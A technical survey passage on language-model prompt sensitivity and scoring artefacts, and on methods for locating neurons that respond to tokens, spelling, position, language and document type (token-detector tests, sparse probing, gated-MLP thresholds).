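| Prompt type | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |
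| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |

Moving a fact into a sentence from another domain roughly halved accuracy on the exact prompts, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The versions without instruction tuning behaved similarly. So the models had learned to depend on something about the form of the sentence.

It is less clear that the models were responding to the sequence of parts of speech. When prompts used the fact's own pattern, models scored almost as well with antonyms as with synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues read as syntax overriding meaning. But the antonym version of the country sentence describes the subject as "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from the object. Lacking a detachment more or less means having a connection, so this prompt keeps much of the original meaning.

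The nonsense prompts better test whether the order of parts of speech alone triggers the answer. The country version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", has the same parts of speech in the same order as the original. If that order were enough, accuracy should have stayed high, but it was only 0.13 to 0.24, no higher than for nonsense that followed another domain's pattern. So a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of the results.

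Shaib and colleagues' scheme for interpreting scores doesn't cover this combination. A model that relies on sentence patterns should do well on both antonym and nonsense prompts, and one that relies on particular words should do badly on both. One possible explanation is that the models learned a frame of common words. The synonym version of the country sentence keeps "is", "to have" and "a", and the antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with", but the nonsense version keeps only "to". Such a frame would still be a surface feature, but an investigator would look for different neurons.

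Memorised pairs could easily explain the nonsense example, but they cannot explain the main result. A model that has seen "Paris" and "France" together many times might answer "France" to almost any question-like string containing "Paris". However, a model that only completed memorised pairs would do well on every prompt type in every pattern, and these models did not. They had probably stored the pairs but needed a familiar sentence to retrieve them.

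The cross-domain answers may not be mistakes. The neutral wording does not say which fact is wanted, so in training the form of the sentence was a useful guide to the relation, just as the reference number was a useful guide to the bank's decision. In one case, the prompt used the country sentence for the United Kingdom, and the model answered "England" when the expected answer was the capital, London. A person who had studied the same training set might have given the same answer. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can tie facts to sentence forms, but it does not measure how often ordinary training does so.

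### Testing models that are already trained

Researchers seldom know which sentence patterns appeared with which examples in a finished model's training data. Shaib and colleagues worked around this by using FlanV2, which was part of OLMo-2's fine-tuning data. FlanV2 turns existing datasets into instructions with a fixed set of templates. They ran each example through every available template, and classified a template as in-domain for that example if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain otherwise. They then tested reworded versions of the templates in both groups.

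The Sentiment140 task is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Accuracy on synonym prompts fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both domains. On nonsense prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.50 in both domains, and OLMo-2-7B scored 0.15 in-domain and 0.14 cross-domain. On E-SNLI, a sentence inference task, none of Llama-4-Maverick's scores changed by more than 0.04 between domains.

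These drops are hard to interpret because the in-domain prompts are, by definition, ones the model has already answered correctly. Suppose a template is confusing when combined with a certain tweet. The model fails, so the template counts as cross-domain, and a version with synonyms is probably confusing too. Accuracy would then be lower on cross-domain prompts even if the model had never linked a sentence pattern to a subject. Running the same procedure on a model that had certainly not trained on FlanV2 would show how much of the drop comes from selecting prompts this way.

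Shaib and colleagues attribute Llama-4's steady scores on E-SNLI to memorised pairs, but memorisation should produce high scores throughout, and Llama-4's ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. The model may instead have inferred the task from the two sentences in the prompt, which are still there to compare when the instruction is nonsense. Tolerating a garbled instruction is therefore not always a fault, since the rest of the prompt may show what the user wants.

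GPT-4o's results on E-SNLI are stranger, because in-domain it scored 0.89 on both antonym and nonsense prompts but only 0.44 on synonym prompts. Reliance on sentence patterns would not make a model do better on broken instructions than on clear ones. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since it searched each reply for the correct label and might have accepted a reply that mentioned several labels. Some scores also seem to come from very few prompts. For example, all of Llama-4's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are multiples of one sixth.

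The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence from existing models is therefore suggestive at most, and the case for the shortcut rests mainly on the fine-tuning experiment. The researchers recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject area, which would be sensible under either reading of that experiment.

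### Sensitivity to the layout of the prompt

Layout is easier to test than wording because people are less likely to disagree about whether an edit changed the prompt's meaning. Few would think that replacing "Answer:" with "ANSWER -" changes the question.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats. It changes capitalisation, spacing, the characters between a label and its text, and the way a list numbers its options. Sensitivity is then the spread in accuracy across formats $p_i$,

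$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i).$$

Testing every format on every example would take a lot of computation, so the researchers adapted a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The method tries formats on small batches of examples, keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and how uncertain that estimate is, and favours formats that could still be the best. It then searches for the worst format in the same way.

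With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a search over 320 formats on GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format. Comparing models in a single format can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

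Newer models have shown similar effects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples at the start of a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Scores for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B still varied by 16 points.

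GPT-4o's spread was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Its average was 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an outlier, about four standard deviations below the average. A spread depends only on the best and worst formats, and it can grow but not shrink as a researcher tries more of them.

Unusual separators may hurt accuracy partly because they leave it unclear where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks they tested, by between 1.5 and 28 points. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a word's value in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing a space with a line break raised the model's attention scores for the right entry by 25%.

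More capable models seem less sensitive to format, though not uniformly. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML found that no format was always best and that format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but still affected it. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured accuracy on seven question-answering tasks with five sets of formatting instructions. The average spread was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22 for Mistral-7B, 55 for Gemma-2-9B and 76 for Phi-4. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Phi-4 is larger than Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

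The clarity of the instructions matters too. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which leave the task to be inferred, with ten that state the task and the permitted answers. The prompts were taken from or modelled on earlier studies where possible. On MMLU, the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with minimal prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with explicit instructions (standard deviation 0.6). On AG News, a news topic classification dataset, however, the same model usually did worse with instructions when judged by its label probabilities.

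Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had one model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, collected Qwen-plus's replies to all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less between versions. The instructions with more consistent scores tended to use specialist terms and explicit directives such as "compare and contrast". Rewriting prompts to include these features reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by about 41%.

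High scores are more consistent partly because scores close to 100 have little room to vary. Some of the rewrites also introduced ambiguity or long irrelevant passages. If a vaguer instruction produces a vaguer reply, the model is responding to meaning, so these results don't isolate sensitivity to form.

### Is the model or the scoring at fault?

A benchmark score depends on the program that marks the answers as well as on the model. If a change of format leads a model to write "The answer is (B)" instead of "B", and the program accepts only "B", measured accuracy falls even though the model chose the same option. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way.

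One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. It used each benchmark's conventional scoring, then used another language model as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with conventional scoring to 0.005 with the judge. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

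For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers and chose the highest, without using the model's written reply. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a particular phrasing. One of the templates included an instruction to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will give "I" a high probability as the first word and the bare letters A to D tiny probabilities, and the most probable of these letters may differ from the one it would eventually write. Pecher and colleagues found the same weakness with minimal prompts, where the probabilities of the permitted labels were often so small that comparing them was close to choosing at random.

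Conventional scoring can be reliable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the marking program simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct answer. Its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Mehta's measurements fit this account. When the instructions asked for JSON, a structured data format, and forbade Markdown code fences, Phi-4 still began 85% of its replies with one. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, task and format, the share of readable replies correlated with accuracy at 0.825. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which left little room in the format that asked for reasoning before the answer. The 76-point spread is still a real failure for someone whose software has to read the replies, but it does not measure how much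 the format affected Phi-4's grasp of the questions.

The objection probably also applies to some of the other results. Su and colleagues used a standard automatic scoring system and did not report having a judge re-mark the answers, so their spreads may partly come from correct answers in an unexpected form. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, the method that proved fragile on multiple-choice questions.

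Yet Hua and colleagues' data suggest that sensitivity is not only an artefact. They asked three people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right every time or wrong every time. The researchers take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but for the other 27%, changing the template made a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. This share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which Gemma-2 may often have been guessing. So these models are still sensitive to form even where their average accuracy is stable, as with the confusable words and pseudo-words described earlier.

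The judges are also language models, and their verdicts can depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two requests that asked for the same thing in different words, which was to choose the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both wordings for eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which concerns judges of how models use software tools, also reports that small changes in wording can shift a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 points. Hua and colleagues' judge had a simpler task, because it only compared a reply with a known answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with the human markers' verdicts overall, but less closely on NarrativeQA, where the answers are short phrases about a story.

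Before looking for neurons, an investigator should read a sample of the failures and separate wrong answers from correct ones that the scoring missed, because the two probably have different causes inside the model. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct label from the activations at each layer of their models. Minimal prompts made these classifiers only slightly less accurate, and the difference appeared mainly in the last layers. The models had apparently computed much of the answer but failed to express it as one of the permitted labels. The neurons to examine for such a failure would be those near the output that affect how the model phrases its reply.

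## Finding neurons that respond to particular tokens and character sequences

Once a test has shown that a model's answers depend on a particular word or spelling, an investigator can look for neurons that respond to it. Token detectors, which are active when a certain token appears and almost never otherwise, are the easiest to find. A detector for "pitch" would be as active in a cricket report as in an account of a sales meeting, so it responds to the token's form rather than its meaning in context, though this alone doesn't make it a shortcut.

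### A test for token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for token detectors in OPT, a family of openly released models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero, and "active" simply means non-zero. The researchers ran over five million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and computer code through the models, and noted whether each neuron was active at each position. They then applied a test in three steps:

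1. Keep a neuron if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the tokens that are left still account for at least 95% of its activations.

They ignored the marker that opens every text, because many neurons are active mostly on that.

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, 700 of them on "weather" and 260 on "Weather". The two tokens account for 96% of its activations, so it passes the first step. If "weather" appears 710 times in the text and "Weather" 265 times, the neuron responds to nearly every instance of both and passes the second step too. But if "Weather" appears 520 times, the neuron responds to only half of those instances, so something else, perhaps the preceding words, must also affect when it is active. The second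 step then removes "Weather", and the neuron fails because "weather" alone accounts for only 70% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons, and smaller models had fewer. Most of the largest model's detectors responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Its detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers did not. An investigator looking for a suspected cue's detector therefore has to search many layers.

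A similar test for three-token sequences, which allowed up to 50 sequences per neuron, also found specialised neurons. Both tests count a faint activation as much as a strong one, so a neuron that responded strongly to "weather" and very weakly to a hundred other words would fail. A neuron that responded to many unrelated n-grams would also fail.

Voita and colleagues also found many "dead" neurons, which were never active in over 20 million tokens. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, whereas the second half of the model had hardly any. The researchers suggest that early layers handle a limited set of shallow patterns, so a large model has enough neurons for some to respond to only one pattern each. Some dead neurons may be unable to activate, and others may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. A neuron that responded only to one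 bank's reference numbers would look dead on general text, so an investigator should also record activations on the inputs that caused the failure.

Unlike the other models, the 350M model had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens. It normalises the residual stream after each block, while the others normalise it before, so a small design choice can apparently change what individual neurons respond to.

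### Detectors that write against their own token

A detector's contribution to the residual stream is less obvious than what activates it. The model computes each token's score as the dot product of the final residual vector and that token's output vector. Taking the dot product of a neuron's output vector $v_j$ and each token's output vector therefore gives a rough estimate of which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

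One neuron in layer 5 of the largest OPT model detects "weather" in four spellings. By this estimate, it raises the scores of "patterns" (0.11) and "conditions" (0.10) the most, and both words often follow "weather". It also lowers the score of "weather" itself by 0.07. Over 80% of the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found lower the scores of their own tokens.

These neurons seem to remove the current token from the residual stream, probably because the stream has to change from representing that token to predicting the next one. OPT uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so if the "weather" vector stayed in the stream, it would raise the score of "weather" as the next word. Researchers had generally assumed that later additions to the stream gradually obscure the current token.

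The 80% figure includes any negative value, however small, and about half of randomly chosen vectors would also qualify. The "weather" neuron lowers the scores of two unrelated fragments, "bart" and "antry", slightly more than it lowers the score of "weather". It is also unclear whether early neurons can be interpreted through the output vocabulary at all. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made the same calculation for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They checked whether the token each neuron promoted most was the one that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the rate rose to about 3.5%, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens.

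This casts more doubt on the "patterns" half of the example than on the "weather" half. Early in the model, the residual stream is still close to the input vectors, so subtracting the "weather" vector should do roughly what it appears to do. But the layers that follow may use a vector that resembles "patterns" for some other purpose.

### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons respond mainly to how far a token is from the start of the text. Position is a surface feature too, and a model that relied on it might change its answer if someone moved a sentence from the top of a letter to the bottom.

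To find such neurons, Voita and colleagues used mutual information, the same quantity that measured how much a cue helps to predict the next token. They ran texts of $T = 2{,}048$ tokens through the models and calculated how often a neuron was active at each position $t$, written $f_t$, and how often it was active overall, $f$. The mutual information between activity and position is then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

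A neuron that is equally active at every position has $f_t = f$ throughout and scores 0. A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ with natural logarithms. The researchers called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05.

This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A neuron that is active 66% of the time in the first half of a text and 34% of the time in the second scores 0.052 and passes, although the words presumably still influence it heavily. A neuron that is active at exactly the first ten positions scores only 0.031 and fails, although position completely determines its activity. It therefore helps to plot $f_t$ as well and check that the plot looks the same for different kinds of text. The clearest positional neurons had the same pattern in encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code.

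In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons were each active in repeating bands of positions. The bands were shifted copies of each other, and together they covered the whole text, with none of the neurons redundant. Larger models had no such neurons and used broader patterns. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models depend less on exact position. But all the OPT models learn a separate vector for each position, and many newer models encode position differently, so the pattern may not hold for them.

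### Letters and spelling

A model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how the token is spelled, yet some neurons respond to spelling. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, each trained from different random weights. Using 100 million tokens, they looked for neurons with a close counterpart in the other copies, which they hypothesized would be easier to interpret. They found that 1–5% of neurons qualified, depending on the model.

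The most common kind of neuron responded to a single word or part of a word, and these were mostly in the first two layers. Many had near-duplicates. For example, several neurons responded to "on", but they differed in how they treated it when it was a separate word, the start of a longer word or the middle of one.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a subgroup they call alphabet neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a single letter standing alone and next most strongly to tokens beginning with that letter. They found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. These neurons would be a natural starting point if a model's answers changed with the first letter of a name. Another neuron was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. Neurons that depend on the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6.

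Models use some neurons to store facts about single tokens, even though they could store those facts in the vector each token starts with. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this vector is too small to hold all the useful information about a token, and that early neurons extend it.

### Reassembling words from their pieces

Many tokens are pieces of words, and a piece such as "ble" means little alone. According to the detokenisation hypothesis, early layers combine these pieces into a representation of the whole word for later layers to use. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues used it to explain the first layers of a model they had trained. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) calls the resulting set of word representations an "inner lexicon", whose entries need not match the tokeniser's vocabulary.

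Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested how the pieces are combined. They gave a model English words that it normally reads as one token, such as "table", both whole and in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". If the model reassembles the word, its residual vector at the second piece should be close to the vector for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity depended on the split, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

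They then copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the two words shared their second piece, as in "poor" and "error", copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring information about the first piece to the second, where the MLP combines the two.

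The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. Models that use rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each position needed five to ten. A detector for a word split into several tokens is therefore most likely to appear at the last token, a few layers into the model.

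Failed reassembly can change what a model predicts. When "advanced" was split into "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" + "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Both inputs spell the same word, so the difference comes entirely from where the tokeniser split it.

It remains unclear whether individual neurons detect whole words. When Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the second layer's MLP output from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly. They take this as evidence that the MLP does not look words up like entries in a dictionary. But the scaling happens after the neurons have responded, so a looked-up word would probably also appear gradually. The experiment also excludes rare words and names, for which reassembly matters most,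 because they have no single-token version to compare with.

### From word endings to topics

Once the model has assembled the words, later layers can respond to broader patterns. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons at random from each of their model's 16 layers and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students described any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages, labelling it shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase and semantic if it was a topic. Geva and colleagues report that shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

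One neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 responded to a combination of word and topic, military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Removing the last token from the passages that most activated 1,600 neurons changed activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with upper neurons depending less on the final word.

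However, a neuron can respond to a topic without responding to contextual meaning. A neuron for television might respond to words like "episode" and "season" regardless of what the passage says about them. The study shows that upper layers depend on more of the text, but a neuron in those layers could still respond mainly to vocabulary.

### What changes in current models

Voita and colleagues' test relies on ReLU's exact zeros. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that gives small negative values for many negative inputs, and most current models have gated MLPs. With input weights $g_j$ for the gate and $u_j$ for the linear input, the activation of a gated neuron is

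$$h_j = \phi(g_j \cdot r)\,(u_j \cdot r), \qquad \phi(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This $\phi$, called SiLU, is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive. As $t$ falls below zero, $\phi$ dips to about $-0.28$ and then returns towards zero. A gate with a negative input is called closed, but it still lets a small value through. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that 62–83% of gates were closed at a typical token in ten gated models. Almost no activation is exactly zero, so an investigator has to choose what counts as active.

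Three made-up neurons show how much depends on the choice:

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Is the gate open? | Is the activation larger than 1 in size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| −1 | 4 | −1.08 | no | yes |

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) counts a neuron as active if its gate is open. This would include the second neuron, which adds almost nothing, and exclude the third. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses the absolute size of the activation, which avoids both problems but treats positive and negative activations alike, even though a neuron may have a different trigger for each sign. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) records how often a neuron is in the top 1% of its layer. This ranking needs no fixed activation threshold, but it counts the same number of neurons as active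 on every input, so it can't show when most of a layer's neurons are inactive.

For token detectors, a reasonable adaptation is to run the three-step test separately on positive and negative activations, and to repeat it with several thresholds. A real detector should pass over a wide range of them. Another option is the score that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2, which needs no threshold. It measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears once the token is known:

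$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2 + \beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of positions with the token, $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the activation at those positions, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance elsewhere and $\sigma^2$ is the variance overall. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a text, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on that word and 0 elsewhere, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The score is about 0.83. If the neuron responded equally to a second word that was just as common, the score for the first would fall to about 0.44.

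The tokens a neuron appears to respond to also depend on whether its activation is measured before or after the nonlinearity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a neuron in a small model with GELU whose weighted input reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on verbs such as "whispered" and falls to around −7 on "is" and "are". The input is larger in magnitude on "is" and "are", but GELU turns −7 into almost exactly zero, so the neuron adds practically nothing at those words. In a gated model, a strongly negative linear input with an open gate would have a large effect.

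There does not seem to be a published count of token detectors in a gated model. The nearest evidence is in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), which compares the input and output weights of neurons in 12 gated models. When a neuron's gate is open, it adds more of what it reads if its linear input weights and output vector point the same way, and removes some if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models, neurons that add more dominated the early-middle layers, and neurons that remove were mostly towards the end. This is roughly the reverse of what earlier work on OPT and GPT-2 suggested, so early-layer detectors that remove information about the tokens they detect may be specific to models without gates. Gerstner and Schütze caution that they compared weights, not responses to tokens, so their results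 and the earlier ones do not measure quite the same thing.

Gated models may also have another way to remove the current token. When a gate is closed, $\phi$ is negative, so a neuron that would normally add more of what it reads subtracts a little instead. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that, mainly because of such neurons, a gated MLP reduces what it reads by 15–46% on average, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of individual directions. So the vector for "weather" could fade from a gated model's residual stream even if no neuron specialises in the word.

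## Finding neurons that respond to language, document type and layout

A text's language, document type and layout each affect many tokens at once, so a search for neurons that detect particular tokens can miss the neurons that respond to these surface features. If an investigator can label passages by one of these features, sparse probing can find neurons that respond to it.

### Sparse probing

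A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes to look for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. To find neurons that respond to French, for example, an investigator would:

1. Label a set of passages as French or not French.
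2. Run the passages through the model and average each neuron's activation over each passage.
3. Choose $k$ neurons from one layer and fit a classifier that predicts the label from their averages.
4. Lower $k$ in steps until it reaches 1, and do the same for every layer.

If $\bar h_j$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ and $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_{j \in S} w_j \bar h_j)}}, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

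A probe that still works at $k=1$ has found a single neuron that separates the two groups. If it works only with several neurons, the model may store the property in superposition, or the property may consist of several narrower properties. For instance, a model could recognise computer code with one neuron for each programming language. In that case only one of the neurons should be active in any passage, which is easy to check.

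Choosing the neurons is the hard part because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 300 trillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger $k$, they fitted a probe to many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated.

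They scored each probe by its precision (the share of passages it calls French that are French) and its recall (the share of French passages it finds), combined as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are French, 200 are Spanish or Italian, and the rest are English. If the label is French, a neuron that responds to all three Romance languages has a recall of 1 but a precision of one third, so its $F_1$ is 0.5. A neuron that responds only to 30 French legal passages has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an $F_1$ of 0.46. The two $F_1$ scores are similar, but low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label (or to several unrelated things), while low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower.

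These results depend on the negative examples. Without the Spanish and Italian passages, the Romance neuron would get a perfect score and look like a French neuron, as would a neuron that responds to any language except English. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe may find a neuron for politics in general, and if they are random tokens, it may find a neuron for people. The negatives therefore need to include near misses of each kind. This is fairly easy for layout, because the same words can appear in two formats, and the paired inputs from a behavioural test can serve as the probe's data.

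Averaging over a passage also loses information. A neuron that responds only to French nouns has a high average activation in French passages, so the probe can't distinguish it from one that responds to all French words. Once the probe has picked out a neuron, an investigator has to check its activations on individual tokens.

### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the Pythia models that were active on nearly every token of a certain kind of passage and on little else. One responded to French, another to code in the programming language Go, and a third to documents from the US patent office. These context neurons were mostly in the middle layers.

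Context neurons seem to help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the 1B model is active on "return" only in Go code. The distinction is useful because "return" in Go is often followed by a result and an error value separated by a comma, whereas in Java it is followed by one value and a semicolon. The programming language is a surface property of the document, but using it to interpret "return" is correct.

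Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such properties get their own neurons because they matter for so many predictions. Compound words such as "social security", by contrast, seem to share neurons in the early layers. Context neurons don't always match human categories exactly. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, and the French neuron also responds to French names in English text. If a model's answers changed when someone replaced an English name with a French one, this neuron would be worth examining.

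To see whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers ablated them one at a time by fixing the activation at zero. This made predictions worse in the context the neuron responds to and barely affected them elsewhere. Ablating one neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons (524,000 compared with 12,000), and the effect of removing one was 40 times smaller. This is roughly what we would expect if the larger model spread the same work over more neurons, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. The larger model might also be better at inferring the language again in later layers.

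Sparse probing tends to hide redundant neurons. If two neurons respond to French equally well, the classifier needs only one of them, and the other goes unnoticed. Researchers can find the others by excluding the neurons already found and probing again, repeating this until accuracy falls. Larger models may also split a property among more specialized neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A single-neuron probe for capital letters could then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capital letters in more detail.

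In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the predicted next token, then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. Several groups handle layout. A group of 11 neurons completes commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, a group of 17 completes closing tags in HTML, and a group of 32 closes parentheses. After the code "class Solution(object", the model predicts "):" with probability 0.96. Without the 32 neurons, it predicts ":" alone with probability 0.92.

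One of these groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of its six main neurons barely affects this prediction, but removing several disrupts it, a pattern that Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. Ablating neurons one at a time would not have revealed this effect. However, their groups accounted for the contribution of even one layer in only 10.3% of new prompts, so much of the model's behaviour may not come from small sets of neurons.

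### Language neurons in newer models

Activation statistics can also identify language neurons without a probe. Tang and colleagues did this in 2024 with an entropy measure. If $q_{jl}$ is neuron $j$'s rate of activity in language $l$, divided by the sum of its rates in all the languages tested, the measure is

$$H_j = -\sum_l q_{jl} \log q_{jl}.$$

A neuron that is equally active in five languages scores $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. One that is active on 40% of German tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other four scores 0.43. Tang and colleagues found that low-scoring neurons were concentrated in the first and last layers. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that they are mainly in the final layers in instruction-tuned models. The context neurons in Pythia are in the middle layers instead, perhaps because the models and measures differ. Searching every layer is therefore safer.

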